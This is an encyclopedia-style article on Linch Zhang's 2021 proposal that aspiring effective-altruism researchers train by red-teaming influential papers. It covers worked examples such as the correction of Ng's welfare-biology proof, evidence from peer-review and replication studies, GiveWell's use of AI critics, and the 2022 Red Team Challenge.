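# Linch Zhang's proposal to red-team published research as a training exercise

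## What Zhang proposed and why

Linchuan (Linch) Zhang, a researcher, posted a short note titled *Red teaming papers as an EA training exercise?* on the Effective Altruism Forum on 22 June 2021. Zhang suggested that people who want to become better researchers should pick an influential paper or blog post and try to find every error in it.

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and community that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Research plays a large part in EA because members want to know where money and careers will help most before committing them. Many members also accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority.

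Zhang posted the proposal on the EA Forum, the movement's main public discussion site, where members post research, vote on it and criticise it. Zhang used the site's least formal format, the shortform (now called a quick take), a brief note that gets less prominence than a full post. Members use it when they are short of time. Lizka Vaintrob (2021), for example, regretted in *Lizka's Quick takes* having no time for "anything in depth" and wrote a shortform instead. Zhang's note is also provisional. Its title ends in a question mark, and Zhang called the idea only "plausibly good".

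Zhang worked at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that tries to influence funders and other decision-makers. In a December 2020 question-and-answer thread, the organisation introduced him as a staff researcher on forecasting and longtermist research who had run forecasting projects on Covid-19, programmed for Google and led several local EA groups. In a staffing breakdown the following summer, Zhang (2021) described himself as full-time and counted one and a half full-time staff on the longtermism team. The team had four paid summer interns, equal to three full-time people. The internship's main aims were to let the interns test and improve their fit for research and to give their managers practice in managing, and research output was secondary.

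The term "red team" seems to come from US military exercises, in which a red team played the enemy and attacked, a blue team defended, and the organisers learned where the defence was weak. Specialists in information security and intelligence analysis adopted the practice, and people in EA then applied the name to research. In their sense, red-teaming a paper or a widely held view means deliberately looking for its errors and for the strongest objections to it. This sense was still unfamiliar in February 2022. Commenting that month on *Idea: Red-teaming fellowships* by MaxRa, JasperGo and colleagues (2022), Aaron Gertler pointed out that a web search for the term mostly turned up software engineering and physical security. *Resource for criticisms and red teaming*, by Lizka Vaintrob and Fin Moorhouse (2022), says that a person need not think the target misguided to find red teaming useful,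 which is also true of the military exercises.

### The shortage of mentors

Zhang's proposal touched on a complaint people were already making on the forum. In *What's wrong with the EA-aligned research pipeline?* (2021), Zhang's colleague Michael Aird described a movement with many open questions and many people who wanted to work on them. Organisations and funders would pay for the work if they could trust the researcher to do it well without much training or vetting. But they often lacked the capacity to vet, train and manage newcomers, and the existing remedies, such as training programmes and one-to-one conversations, took up the time of the same senior people. Aird thought many newcomers never tried a project alone because they didn't know which question to choose, how to divide it up or where to look for earlier work, and feared doing it badly without a mentor.

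Aird had done no interviews or surveys, and acknowledged this as a weakness. Readers also disagreed about which work was most short of experienced people's time. One commenter quoted Denise Melchin, from a fund for movement-building, who thought that field lacked mentoring and active outreach, not people to vet applications. Another participant replied that other grantmakers in the discussion where Melchin said this had pointed at least partly to vetting.

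In *Intervention options for improving the EA-aligned research pipeline*, posted on 28 May 2021 under the name MichaelA, Aird ranked 19 possible remedies very roughly by how promising they seemed. New and larger research organisations came first, and better options for mentorship and feedback came tenth. Buck Shlegeris, then assessing grants for the EA Infrastructure Fund, gave mentorship more weight. He went through the whole list in a reply that Aird quoted in full, and put "access to mentorship" first among his conclusions.

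Part of his reasoning was that mentoring takes much more time than making grants. A grant to a beginner who already had a mentor took Shlegeris about two hours: half an hour each with the applicant and the mentor, plus an hour of overhead. If grants ran for four months, he could handle grants for forty people in five hours a week. Shlegeris wanted working researchers to spend an hour or two a week mentoring. If each of the forty beginners needed that much, mentoring them all would take 40 to 80 hours a week.

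Shlegeris wrote that there was spare capacity to manage students of exceptional promise, and that he would happily have managed three more of them. The shortage of mentors affected able people just below that level. He advised them to first acquire a specific skill that takes less supervision, such as reviewing the biology literature or "clearly synthesizing disparate and confusing arguments". Finding errors in published work would fit that advice, though it fits less well with his remark in the same reply that doing research projects without a mentor is much worse than doing them with one.

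On 11 June Zhang commented under Aird's list, arguing that the movement should also win over researchers who were already senior. He posted his own note on 22 June, and the next day Aird copied its text into a comment under the same list.

### The exercise

Zhang proposed that the learner first choose a "seminal" paper or blog post, preferably by a respected member of the movement, or something else that members treat as especially important. Few other people would care about flaws in an obscure text, though it might teach the learner just as much.

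The learner then does a "deep dive", trying to identify all the errors, both empirical and conceptual. An empirical error is a mistake about the facts, such as a miscopied figure or a misreported study. A conceptual error is a mistake in reasoning, which can occur even when every figure is right. Zhang gave no example of either in the note, but a later comment of his, in *All of Linch's Comments + Replies*, provides a good example of a conceptual error. Children of tall parents tend to be shorter than their parents, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Parents of tall children also tend to be shorter than their children. Because the pattern runs in both directions, it cannot be a cause, so an author who writes as if some force pulled each generation towards the average has made a conceptual error.

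Finding all the errors in a paper is much harder than finding one good objection. The reader can't stop at the weakest paragraph, and also has to check the paragraphs that look solid, follow the citations and redo the sums.

Zhang set no time limit, format or pass mark, and did not tell the learner to publish. But two of the benefits he claimed, better job prospects and corrections to the movement's views, depend on other people reading the result, so the natural end product is a written critique.

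Zhang was unsure who could do this. He suspected that smart high school graduates could, and was certain that people finishing a decent degree in a science or social science could. He offered no evidence for either estimate, and he may have been a poor judge of how hard the task is for others. Years later he called spotting conceptual errors of a certain form in blog posts "a core competency of mine", and said that most forum users were less good at finding errors.

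An AI-generated abstract of Zhang's note in Pablo Stafforini's online bibliography contains much that is not in the text Aird copied, including a list of suggested targets, a plan for a review consultancy and a comparison with Jepsen, a project that tests databases.

Several other checking practices resemble Zhang's exercise. In an epistemic spot check, a reader tests a handful of a book's claims to decide how far to trust the rest. Shlegeris proposed paying people $500 for a book review, with such checks as an optional extra. A minimal-trust investigation, a term the writer Holden Karnofsky introduced in November 2021, starts from a claim rather than a text. The investigator checks the claim without relying on anyone else's judgment, and the investigation can succeed by confirming it. Karnofsky's example was the claim that insecticide-treated bed nets are a cheap and effective way to prevent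 malaria. In a "hypothetical apostasy", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in 2009, a writer makes the strongest possible case against a view he or she holds dear, whereas Zhang's learner may start with no view about the target.

### What the learner was to gain

Zhang hoped that learners would develop "a healthy skepticism of the existing EA orthodoxy". He wanted their doubts to rest on specific beliefs about why things ought to be different, rather than on "weirdness heuristics" (dismissing an idea because it sounds odd) or a feeling that EA's goals clash with those of their own tribe.

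In the Rethink Priorities thread, for example, one researcher put the number of living nematodes, a kind of worm, at about 440 quintillion, which seems like a reason to work on their welfare even if the chance that they feel anything is very low. A reader who laughs at worm welfare is using a weirdness heuristic, but one who has checked the population estimate, or can explain why multiplying very large numbers by very small probabilities stops being a sound guide to action, has an objection that the other side can answer or concede. The researcher raised the worry about small probabilities in the same answer.

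Raising doubts of this kind requires knowledge, and Zhang counted that knowledge as a benefit in its own right. The learner comes to understand at least one topic well enough to point out errors in it, which reading for general interest doesn't require. Vaintrob and Moorhouse later went further, arguing that scrutinising an idea takes skills very similar to those needed to generate a new one, which would make the exercise training for original research too. Zhang was less sure of that, and listed among his reservations the possibility that critique matters less than a research vision of one's own.

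He also expected learners to form their own sense of which claims are likely to be right or wrong, at what he called the object level and the meta level. At the object level, this might be a feel for the usual size of an effect in some field. The meta level concerns how claims arise and spread. For example, Vaintrob and Moorhouse describe key claims that "snowball" after somebody tentatively suggests them. A learner who has traced a few citations back to a guess will probably be more skeptical of other figures that are stated confidently.

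The remaining personal benefits concern jobs and access to training. Zhang thought a critique would provide "legible" career capital, at least within EA. Career capital means the skills, contacts and visible achievements that help a person get later work, and it is legible when others can easily recognise it. This is directly relevant to Aird's complaint about vetting, because an employer who already knows the target paper can check an alleged error far faster than they can assess a beginner's original research on an unfamiliar question.

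Zhang argued that the exercise would use less of the movement's scarce mentoring because it needs relatively little outside guidance. He thought it would also help people who have weaker social skills, have few contacts or live far from other members. He expected this to reduce their disadvantage but not remove it, writing that they would not feel "(as much)" at a disadvantage.

Zhang did not explain why so little guidance would be enough, but Aird's list of obstacles suggests a reason. The target text gives the learner a question, breaks it into claims and cites much of the earlier work, all of which beginners working alone had trouble finding. Literature reviews, a related kind of work, offer some evidence too. Jamie Harris, who had written quite a few at the Sentience Institute, commented under Aird's list in July 2021 that colleagues' help had come mostly at the start and end of each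 project, with the vast majority of the work done independently in between. But Harris was already a working researcher and still found that help useful. A school leaver with no mentor has nobody at hand to point out that an apparent error is really a misreading. Comments on the forum could fill part of the gap if somebody who knows the subject reads the critique and replies.

The last benefit Zhang listed extends beyond the learner. In "some cases", he wrote, the errors are "actually quite big" and worth correcting the movement on. A learner who finds nothing important may still come to know a subject well, but the other benefits depend partly on whether the errors are real and important. Zhang foresaw that learners might find only trivial slips or mistake sound arguments for errors. A list of trivial slips will not impress an employer, and mistaking sound arguments for errors leaves a newcomer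 with worse judgment than before.

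## Can beginners find errors that matter?

Zhang's note ends with three doubts about the exercise. First, he knew of nobody who had written a really good critique just for the sake of writing one. The critiques he found most exciting came mostly from people who noticed errors while trying to understand something for themselves. Second, deliberate fault-finding might turn up trivial or imaginary errors. Third, training in criticism might make people less bold and imaginative in their own research.

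Few people may have tried to write critiques for their own sake, so the lack of good ones is weak evidence that it can't be done. Zhang did name two good public critiques and said he had private examples too.

### Groff's correction of Ng

In 1995 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed "welfare biology", the study of how well or badly animals' lives go. His paper included a proof that suffering exceeds enjoyment among wild animals. Zach Groff, an economics PhD student at Stanford, found a mistake in the proof and published the correction with Ng. *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?* (Groff and Ng, 2019) explains the model and the mistake.

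In the model, enjoyment rewards behaviour that leads to reproduction and suffering penalises behaviour that doesn't. Both feelings use up resources, since otherwise animals would have evolved to feel unlimited amounts of each. Natural selection favours the largest gap between reward and penalty for a given expected use of resources. If n animals fail to reproduce for each one that succeeds, with n greater than 1, suffering occurs n times as often as enjoyment. Selection therefore saves resources by making each failing animal suffer less than each successful animal enjoys.

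Ng assumed that the same curve, f, relates resources to intensity of feeling for both enjoyment and suffering, and that it is concave, meaning that each extra unit of resources adds less feeling than the one before. Let x be the resources spent on a successful animal's enjoyment and y those spent on a failing animal's suffering. Ng correctly derived that the best split satisfies n·f′(x) = f′(y), where f′ is the slope of the curve. He then argued from a diagram that total suffering, n·f(y), must be greater than total enjoyment, f(x), and called this result the Buddhist Premise.

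The last step doesn't follow. If the curve is concave, y must be smaller than x, but each animal's suffering could shrink enough to more than offset the larger number of animals that suffer. Groff and Ng's counterexample is a curve in which feeling equals resources raised to the power ¾. This curve is concave, as Ng required, but a successful animal's enjoyment is n³ times as intense as a failing animal's suffering, where n is the number of failures for each success. With ten failures for each success, enjoyment is 1,000 times as intense, so total enjoyment is a hundred times total suffering. With a power of ⅓, the curve flattens faster, and total suffering is about three times total enjoyment. With a power of ½, the totals are equal.

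Rearranging the equation that Ng got right gives n = f′(y)/f′(x). Substituting this into n·f(y) > f(x) gives the correct condition, f(y)·f′(y) > f(x)·f′(x). Each side is half the slope of the squared curve, f². Because y is smaller than x, suffering exceeds enjoyment if f² is concave too. Biologists have no obvious evidence on whether it is. Groff and Ng also tried a logarithmic curve, partly because people perceive differences in a stimulus roughly logarithmically. Even with that curve, either suffering or enjoyment could predominate, depending on the resources available, and a higher failure rate could push the balance either way.

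The correction removes an argument for net suffering but doesn't show that enjoyment predominates. Ng had also argued informally that most animals have far more offspring than can survive, so the typical life is short and ends badly. Groff, in a talk of the same title, said that the correction doesn't directly challenge this argument. But in a forum summary, Groff pointed out that the argument leaves out the model's tendency for suffering to become less severe as it becomes more likely.

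The error mattered in practice because some writers had treated animal suffering as a reason to destroy habitats. Groff and Ng recommended more research, and keeping to conventional views on conservation until the results are known. Groff also found that many works cited Ng's paper, or cited several sources that all relied on it. But Brian Tomasik, whose essays on wild animals had been influential, replied to the summary that he had never considered the proof more than an extremely weak argument. Groff agreed that such a speculative argument deserved little weight. Tomasik attributed most of the disagreement about nature to differences in moral values. Another reader had thought that most people who looked deeply into the subject were sure of net suffering, and learned from the discussion that they weren't.

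Most errors matter much less than Ng's, including some in Groff and Ng's paper. In one line they write the excess of suffering over enjoyment as S − nE, where their appendix correctly has nS − E. A footnote gives the chance of failure as p − 1 instead of 1 − p. Neither slip affects the results. More interestingly, their formula for the resources spent on suffering turns negative when resources are scarce and failure is common. The best split is then to spend nothing on suffering, so enjoyment exceeds suffering and their conclusion still holds. A learner who reported all three problems would have found real errors, but none that give a reason to think differently about wild animals.

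The counterexample needs only undergraduate calculus, which supports Zhang's guess that people finishing a science degree could do the exercise. But the proof had been in print for over twenty years before anyone published the correction, and Groff was a graduate student working on welfare economics, the field the argument came from.

### The critique of Giving Green

Zhang's other example was a forum post from early 2021 by the user alexrjl about Giving Green, a new organisation that recommended climate charities and carbon offsets. Alex was a forecaster and occasional independent researcher. He also volunteered for SoGive, which advises donors, and had spent about 20 hours that year on calls with donors and organisations, some of them in the climate field. Three people, including Zhang, commented on early drafts of the post.

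Alex examined three of Giving Green's original recommendations and disagreed with all of them. Giving Green had called climate activism neglected on the basis of funding data from 2011 to 2015. But the income of the activist group it recommended, the Sunrise Movement Education Fund, had grown almost tenfold between 2015 and 2018 and quadrupled the following year. Giving Green had also said there was "strong" evidence that BURN's cooking stoves reduce emissions. Alex found that this evidence came from a single randomised trial, designed mainly to study how pricing affects what people will pay, with a follow-up of 154 people after 18 months. The third recommendation was Climeworks, which removes carbon dioxide from the air for about $1,000 a ton. Giving Green hadn't mentioned that the company already had substantial funding from the payments firm Stripe. Alex also objected that Giving Green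 had no quantitative model of cost-effectiveness.

Alex showed Giving Green the post before publishing it. Dan Stein, replying for the organisation, thanked him for this and conceded that the website should make clearer that Giving Green preferred policy charities to offsets, and that modelling the cost-effectiveness of offsets would be worthwhile. Stein rejected most of the other points. He thought that modelling something as uncertain as political activism gave only "science-y false precision", defended the stove trial as good evidence on fuel use, and called budget growth a poor measure of neglect. Alex answered that the growth at least meant that Giving Green shouldn't rely on figures from 2015. A climate specialist at Founders Pledge, which also recommends charities, shared almost all of Alex's concerns, though Founders Pledge had an interest in the matter because it had been first to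 recommend the charity that Alex preferred. Giving Green then said that it was interested in taking on a volunteer or contractor to strengthen its research.

Relying on outdated figures is a mistake by almost any standard, but declining to build a model is a choice about method, and the two sides never agreed on it. A learner who picks a charity evaluation or a forum essay may well end up in a dispute like this, with no counterexample to settle it. Alex also had much more experience than a school leaver, including knowledge of how other evaluators worked.

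### Planted errors in medical papers

Two successful critiques don't show how often people who look for errors find them. Better evidence comes from medical journals, where researchers have planted errors in papers and counted how many reviewers caught.

*Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) reports a randomised trial with 609 reviewers at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. The researchers took three published reports of randomised trials, disguised them, and inserted nine major and five minor errors into each. All the reviewers assessed the first paper. One group then attended a day-long workshop, another received a self-teaching package, and a control group had no training. The reviewers assessed the second paper two to three months later, and the third about six months after that.

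*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), a later analysis, reports that reviewers found an average of only 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper. They most often noticed biased randomisation, a flaw that textbooks warn about, and were particularly likely to miss errors about the study's context.

Training helped a little. On the second paper, the self-taught group found an average of 3.14 major errors and the workshop group 2.96, compared with 2.13 for the control group. By the third paper the control group had partly caught up, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for earlier scores and multiple comparisons. Most trained reviewers had expected their reviews to improve, including 81% of the workshop participants who answered the question, so learners' own sense of progress is a poor measure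 of how much they have improved.

*What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a later review by the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, covered ten trials. Only one, evidently the *BMJ* trial again, measured error detection. Cochrane reports that reviewers in that trial found 3.25 of nine errors with training and 2.7 without, and rates the certainty of this evidence as low.

The self-taught reviewers did at least as well as those who attended a workshop, which gives some support to Zhang's claim that the exercise needs little guidance. Seniority doesn't seem to matter much either. In *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, Callaham and Tercier (2007) compared the backgrounds of 306 experienced reviewers with editors' ratings of 2,856 reviews. According to *Peer Review*, an overview of the practice, they found that no identifiable type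 of formal training or experience predicted performance. Schroter and colleagues, however, cite earlier research linking extended training in epidemiology and statistics with better reviews. All of these studies involved working reviewers, so they can't show what a school leaver would find.

The numbers may also understate what Zhang's learner could do. Reviewers in the *BMJ* trial spent a little under two hours on a paper, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, while a deep dive could take weeks. Some may have stopped looking once they had found enough to reject the paper. But they had a familiar list of flaws to check, since the rules for a good randomised trial are well established. There is no such list for an essay on longtermism, and many of its weaknesses are likely to concern context and assumptions, which the reviewers were worst at assessing.

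The trial also doesn't settle Zhang's worry about imaginary errors, because the researchers counted the planted errors that reviewers found but not their false alarms. Their method suggests that planting errors in the text would improve the exercise, because learners could then find out which ones they missed, which they can't do with a real paper.

### Students who repeat experiments

Psychology students have also tested published work by rerunning the experiments. *Eleven years of student replication projects* (Boyce, Mathur and Frank, 2023) analysed 176 replications from a graduate methods course at Stanford. Within ten weeks, each student chose a published finding, rebuilt the study, registered a plan in advance, collected new data (usually online) and wrote a report. Many were in their first year of graduate school.

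The replications succeeded 49% of the time, as scored subjectively by the teaching staff and a second rater. In the 136 cases that allowed a numerical comparison, 61 results (45%) fell within the range predicted from the original study, compared with the roughly 95% expected if both studies were measuring the same effect. So relative beginners who set out to test published work can produce important evidence about it. Students generally expected the replications to succeed, so they are less likely to have been hunting for failures.

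But a study can fail to replicate even if it contains no error, and Boyce and colleagues don't treat the failures as proof that the original results were false. Some replications had too few participants or careless ones, and more than half moved a laboratory study online. In many cases, perhaps most, nobody could tell why the result had changed. The students also had teachers, a budget and a report template, all of which Zhang's learner would lack.

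Conceptual research usually has no experiment to repeat. The closest equivalent is to reconstruct an argument from its premises and check whether the conclusion still follows, as Groff did with Ng's proof. Some EA research does rest on experiments or spreadsheet calculations, and checking that work is much closer to replication.

Zhang hoped that learners would develop a feel for which claims are likely to be right, and the course's 176 projects do reveal some patterns. Studies that exposed each participant to every condition scored 0.65 on average for replication success, against 0.36 for studies that compared separate groups. A student who replicated one study could not have seen this, so learners may need to check several papers to develop reliable rules of thumb. As for the worry about boldness, Boyce and colleagues argue that replication often gives students more useful results than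 designing their own experiments from scratch, and that it prepares them for original work. They didn't test whether it makes students more or less imaginative.

### AI models as critics

Learners now also have AI models that can criticise a paper in minutes. GiveWell, which researches the cost-effectiveness of charities, has used them to red-team its own work. Its staff ask a model to research a health programme and look for places where GiveWell's reports differ from the published literature. They then ask it for sources for any criticism that seems credible, because demanding many citations at the start had produced worse criticisms.

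The method gave GiveWell a handful of worthwhile leads for each programme, and its researchers spent about 75 minutes per programme reviewing the output. It worked best on topics with plenty of published research that GiveWell had not yet studied closely, such as syphilis treatment. It worked badly for insecticide-treated bed nets, which GiveWell had already studied in depth, and for malaria vaccines, which had little published literature. GiveWell had not rigorously compared the method with having researchers search the literature themselves.

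These judgments are about models that are already out of date. GiveWell has since built a system of several AI agents that performs better than the original. Most of the agents act as different kinds of critic, and a few check quality. GiveWell's staff expected a first pass by AI to be worthwhile in almost all cases by the end of 2026.

This lowers the value of many of the errors a learner might find. An organisation that can easily get a list of outdated figures and overlooked studies has less reason to be impressed by a beginner who supplies one. A model could now make the sort of discovery Alex made about the age of Giving Green's funding data, and could probably find the gap in Ng's proof too.

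Somebody still has to decide which criticisms are correct and important, and GiveWell's researchers spent their 75 minutes on this. Zhang's worry about trivial and imaginary errors now applies to the model's list too, and sorting that list would be good practice for a learner. But sorting it takes the kind of knowledge that Zhang expected learners to gain from reading closely, and a learner who consults the model first may never do that reading. Learners would do better to work through the paper alone and write down the errors and how much each one matters before comparing their list with the model's.

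## Fellowships and team training built on the idea

On 2 February 2022, Max Räuker (MaxRa on the EA Forum) and three co-authors proposed "red-teaming fellowships", in which small groups would criticise an EA idea together. A fellowship here is a part-time course of reading and discussion, like those EA groups run for newcomers. In an edit to the post, they credited Zhang with having had "the same idea" half a year earlier and teased him for not following Aaron Gertler's advice to turn his note into a full post. The wording suggests they had thought of it independently and heard about Zhang's note afterwards.

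### The fellowship proposal

Applicants would ideally already know EA well, for example from an advanced reading course, and might have to submit writing samples. Organisers would divide them into groups of three or four and offer a choice of topics. Each group would spend four to eight weeks on background reading, then two or three working days looking for weaknesses in its target. It would finish a write-up by a set date.

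The worked example concerns lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human operator. For four weeks, the fellows read about and discuss AI governance, the weapons and the relevant policy. They then spend two full-day sprints on a hypothetical report titled "Why EAs should work on bans of autonomous lethal weapons". Organisers and volunteer researchers comment on the write-up. The fellows revise it, send it to interested parties such as the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the issue, and possibly post it on the forum.

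A learner following Zhang's note works alone, with no deadline and no guarantee that anyone will read the result. The fellowship provides a supervisor, a deadline and an audience, but supervision takes up some of the mentoring time that Zhang hoped to save. MaxRa and colleagues wrote that the fellowship would "greatly benefit" from experienced researchers' mentorship and feedback. Each learner would still need less of a mentor's time than with one-to-one mentoring, because one organiser could look after several groups.

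The task also differs from Zhang's in that several of the suggested topics assign the fellows a side, such as making the best case against donating to a recommended charity. Someone checking a paper for errors can report finding none, but a fellow who has been assigned a side has to produce objections whether or not they are convincing.

MaxRa and colleagues also worried that unconstructive critiques could cause discontent within the movement and make it look uncooperative to outsiders, and that fellows working on sensitive subjects without proper supervision could spread hazardous information. They thought advice from experienced members could probably prevent this.

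### Objections and replies

The blogger Applied Divinity Studies liked the idea but thought most of the suggested topics were poor targets. The blogger argued that EA has surprisingly little consensus to attack, because members already disagree about whether this is the most important century, whether to fund health care for the poor or AI safety, and whether utilitarianism is true. The blogger thought other topics mattered too little. For example, the movement spends so little on shrimp that proving them morally unimportant would move hardly any money.

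Applied Divinity Studies doubted that the important questions had already had enough scrutiny. The blogger argued that nothing reliably directs members' attention to them, and that it feels "a bit wrong" to challenge philosophers like William MacAskill or Nick Bostrom. But much of the discussion of some questions is private or undocumented, which makes criticising them unsuited to beginners. The blogger suggested bringing in outside experts, such as development economists to evaluate GiveWell, and commissioning historians to write about philanthropy and the collapse of past civilisations.

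Räuker agreed with much of this, especially the idea of using outside experts, and considered asking forum users which ideas they wanted red-teamed. But he thought the objection overlooked the fellowship's value as a first step towards bigger projects, and the ties people form by working on something serious together. This is a good defence of the fellowship as training, for which a question about shrimp may be good enough. It does less to support the authors' other claim, that fellows would increase scrutiny of key EA ideas.

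Vaidehi Agarwalla wanted to organise and join such a fellowship but disliked the name because of its associations with the military and intelligence agencies. She suggested asking "what if X were wrong?" instead of "why is X wrong?", which allows for the answer that X is right.

Aaron Scher worried that a group might write a decent critique that the right people never read. He proposed choosing each topic with a researcher who wanted that idea tested and promised feedback at the end, even if only on a two-page summary. He was unsure about the plan because he saw some irony in asking people what they would like others to criticise. Researchers may well volunteer claims they already doubt rather than ones they take for granted.

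Michael Aird, who had written about the shortage of mentors, thought somebody should run the programme and that a more detailed plan had a decent chance of being funded.

### The Red Team Challenge

Training for Good took up the idea within weeks. The organisation had started in 2021 with a seed grant of $175,000, according to *Training for Good*, a profile on the website of Charity Entrepreneurship, the charity incubator that launched it. Its co-founder Cillian Crosson posted *Apply for Red Team Challenge* on 18 March 2022 and wrote that a forum post had "directly inspired" the programme. That post was evidently the fellowship proposal, since Räuker told a volunteer in its comments on 7 April that Training for Good was "currently running with the idea". Any influence from Zhang's note was therefore indirect, and there may have been none if Räuker and his co-authors did think of the idea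 independently.

The challenge was due to run from 7 May to 4 June. Participants attended a two-to-three-hour workshop on red-teaming, then worked for four weeks in teams of two to four. A panel of experienced EA researchers would give each team feedback and choose a winner. Training for Good encouraged every team to publish on the forum. The aims were close to Zhang's. Participants would test whether research suited them, practise taking arguments apart and publish something "low-stakes" to build career capital.

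Crosson expected each person to spend about 16 hours on the critique, the same as the two full-day sprints in the fellowship proposal. The challenge was open to anyone, though Crosson had in mind people with at least 30 hours' exposure to EA and an interest in research careers. Applied Divinity Studies had asked for more knowledgeable critics, but the challenge didn't include the weeks of reading that the fellowship would have required beforehand.

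Training for Good asked forum users to suggest targets, as Räuker had considered doing. *$100 bounty for the best ideas to red team* offered $100 for the best suggestion and $50 each for the next two. Training for Good then gave participants a list, *Red Teaming Topics*, but they could also choose their own targets. The list included GiveWell's reasons for recommending each of nine charities, the claim that wild animals' lives are bad on balance, any chapter of Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, and a proposal to buy coal mines. Participants could also argue against holding the forum's criticism contest. The contest's organisers wrote in *Pre-announcing a contest for critiques and red teaming* (2022) that it should "complement, rather than duplicate" the challenge.

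Most of these targets were more important than shrimp, but many were very large for 16 hours' work. Teams had to choose one by 9 May, two days after the workshop.

### A critique of Tarsney's model

Thirty-five people in ten teams took part, and at least four teams published their critiques. Friedman, Woodworth and Lonsberry chose philosopher Christian Tarsney's paper *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, which later appeared in the journal *Synthese*. Tarsney asks whether people can predict the far future well enough for longtermism to guide their choices. He compares spending on preventing human extinction with spending on public health.

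Let p be the probability that the spending prevents extinction within the next 1,000 years. After that, some unrelated event, such as an asteroid strike, may wipe out the difference it made. If such events occur at a constant rate of r per year, the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt). The expected benefit is p times the total future value of civilisation, with each year's value multiplied by e^(−rt).

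The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* describes two versions of the model. In one, humanity stays on Earth and stops growing, so the total is proportional to 1/r. In the other, humanity settles other star systems and its value grows with the cube of time, so the total is roughly proportional to 1/r⁴. If disruptive events are ten times rarer, the benefit is ten times larger in the first version and 10,000 times larger in the second. The model therefore favors longtermism if such events are extremely rare, or if they are moderately rare and humanity spreads through space.

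Friedman and colleagues first objected to the 1,000-year delay. Skeptics who doubt that anyone can predict an action's effects ten years ahead won't accept that those effects last for a thousand. But p already includes the chance that humanity survives that long because of the spending, so the objection applies to how Tarsney estimated p. He supposed that humanity could raise its chance of survival by one percentage point by devoting all its resources to the task for 1,000 years, and scaled this down to a budget of $1 million. Their skeptic reasonably asks how anyone could know the one-point figure, and whether the money might do harm.

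Their best point concerns how Tarsney handled uncertainty. He assigned small minimum probabilities to very good futures, including a one-in-a-million chance that each settled star would support about 10²⁰ units of value a year. His result is a true minimum only if the remaining space futures are not bad on average, which he assumed in a footnote. Friedman and colleagues replied that space settlers might create suffering on the same scale. If the only other possibilities were a modestly good future worth 10⁴ units per star and a terrible one worth −10²⁰, the average would be negative if the terrible future were more than 10⁻¹⁶ times as likely as the good one. (They put this threshold at 10⁻¹⁴, which is stricter than necessary.) They didn't think correcting the assumption would change the paper's conclusion, but they were right that it needed a defence.

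They also objected that the conclusion may depend on a combination of assumptions with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁸. Anyone who lets such tiny probabilities decide what to do is vulnerable to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger promises an astronomical reward for your wallet. A large enough reward, multiplied by even a minuscule chance that the stranger is honest, outweighs everything else. Tarsney had already acknowledged in his abstract that the case for longtermism might require tolerating this kind of reasoning, so the critics were disputing how much weight to give a known problem.

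Tarsney sent comments, which the team quoted in a footnote. His tentative view was that ethics only requires people to avoid options that are "stochastically dominated". One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some. Because the world is already full of other risks, he thought this rule would lead people to roughly maximise expected value, provided the relevant probabilities "aren't too small". That gives him a possible way to refuse the mugger. Nobody replied to the critique on the forum.

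The critique contains an arithmetic slip of its own. The imaginary skeptic argues that preventing extinction would be worthwhile even if only people alive today counted, because seven billion people would each gain about 40 years, for a total of 28 billion years of life. The correct total is 280 billion, which makes the argument ten times stronger.

### The other published critiques

In *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, Simon and Vasco judged Karnofsky's forecasts reasonable. He had put the chance of "transformative" AI, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Simon and Vasco took the three of his sources that gave numerical forecasts, fitted probability curves to their figures for 2036 and 2100, and combined the curves in several ways. The results ranged from 8% to 25%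 for 2036, 11% to 42% for 2060, and 18% to 80% for 2100. Karnofsky's 50% for 2060 is above the range, but two of the three sources also gave about 50% for that year.

This shows that Karnofsky reported his sources fairly, but not that the forecasts were good. Simon and Vasco listed the credentials of the experts who reviewed those sources, but didn't analyse the reviews themselves. Karnofsky did make a correction after reading an earlier version of their work, adding a note that one of his sources had not been through review. A commenter then found that Simon and Vasco had swapped the dates 2040 and 2090 in a table, and they fixed it.

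A team of five wrote *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction*, a reply to an essay by Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz. Most of the five were new to the subject, and the team committed to the critical side before doing much research. They argued that humanity, if it survives, might spread wild-animal suffering to other planets or create digital minds that suffer, and that perhaps no amount of happiness can compensate for the worst suffering. One reader pointed out that the formal version of this last argument listed three possible attitudes to trading torture for happiness but left out a fourth.

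At the end each author gave a personal probability that reducing extinction risk is good. Three said 85%, 55% and 50%, and a fourth said 95% for risks from AI and 75% for other risks. Aaron, the fifth, gave only 30% for a magic button that lowered the risk of extinction and changed nothing else, but 75% for the work people actually do, mainly because work on AI safety might also prevent terrible futures in which humanity survives. He concluded that the two questions were almost unrelated in practice, and that efforts against purely all-or-nothing threats, such as supervolcanoes, might be a waste or even harmful. The authors said the project was hard and that they had all learned from it. Judging by their probabilities, most of them remained unconvinced by the case they had agreed to make, so a reader would be wrong to count the critique as five votes against reducing extinction risk.

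Another team did something very close to what Zhang had in mind, spending seven weeks on the chapter of *The Precipice* in which Ord compares the risks to humanity. They complained that he estimated the size of each risk but hardly discussed how easy it would be to reduce. They also traced one of his rules, that spending should be proportional to risk when nobody knows which risks are easier to reduce, to what seemed to be its original source, and found that its author had conjectured it without proof.

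### The end of the programme

Training for Good never ran the challenge again. In its first year it tried about seven programmes and dropped six. Charity Entrepreneurship says Training for Good considered those six less promising than the fellowships it kept, which place people in policy and journalism jobs. The most successful fellowship had placed seven people in European think tanks. Training for Good valued these programmes partly because it could see within about six months whether participants were getting job offers. That test is much harder to apply to a month-long exercise in criticism.

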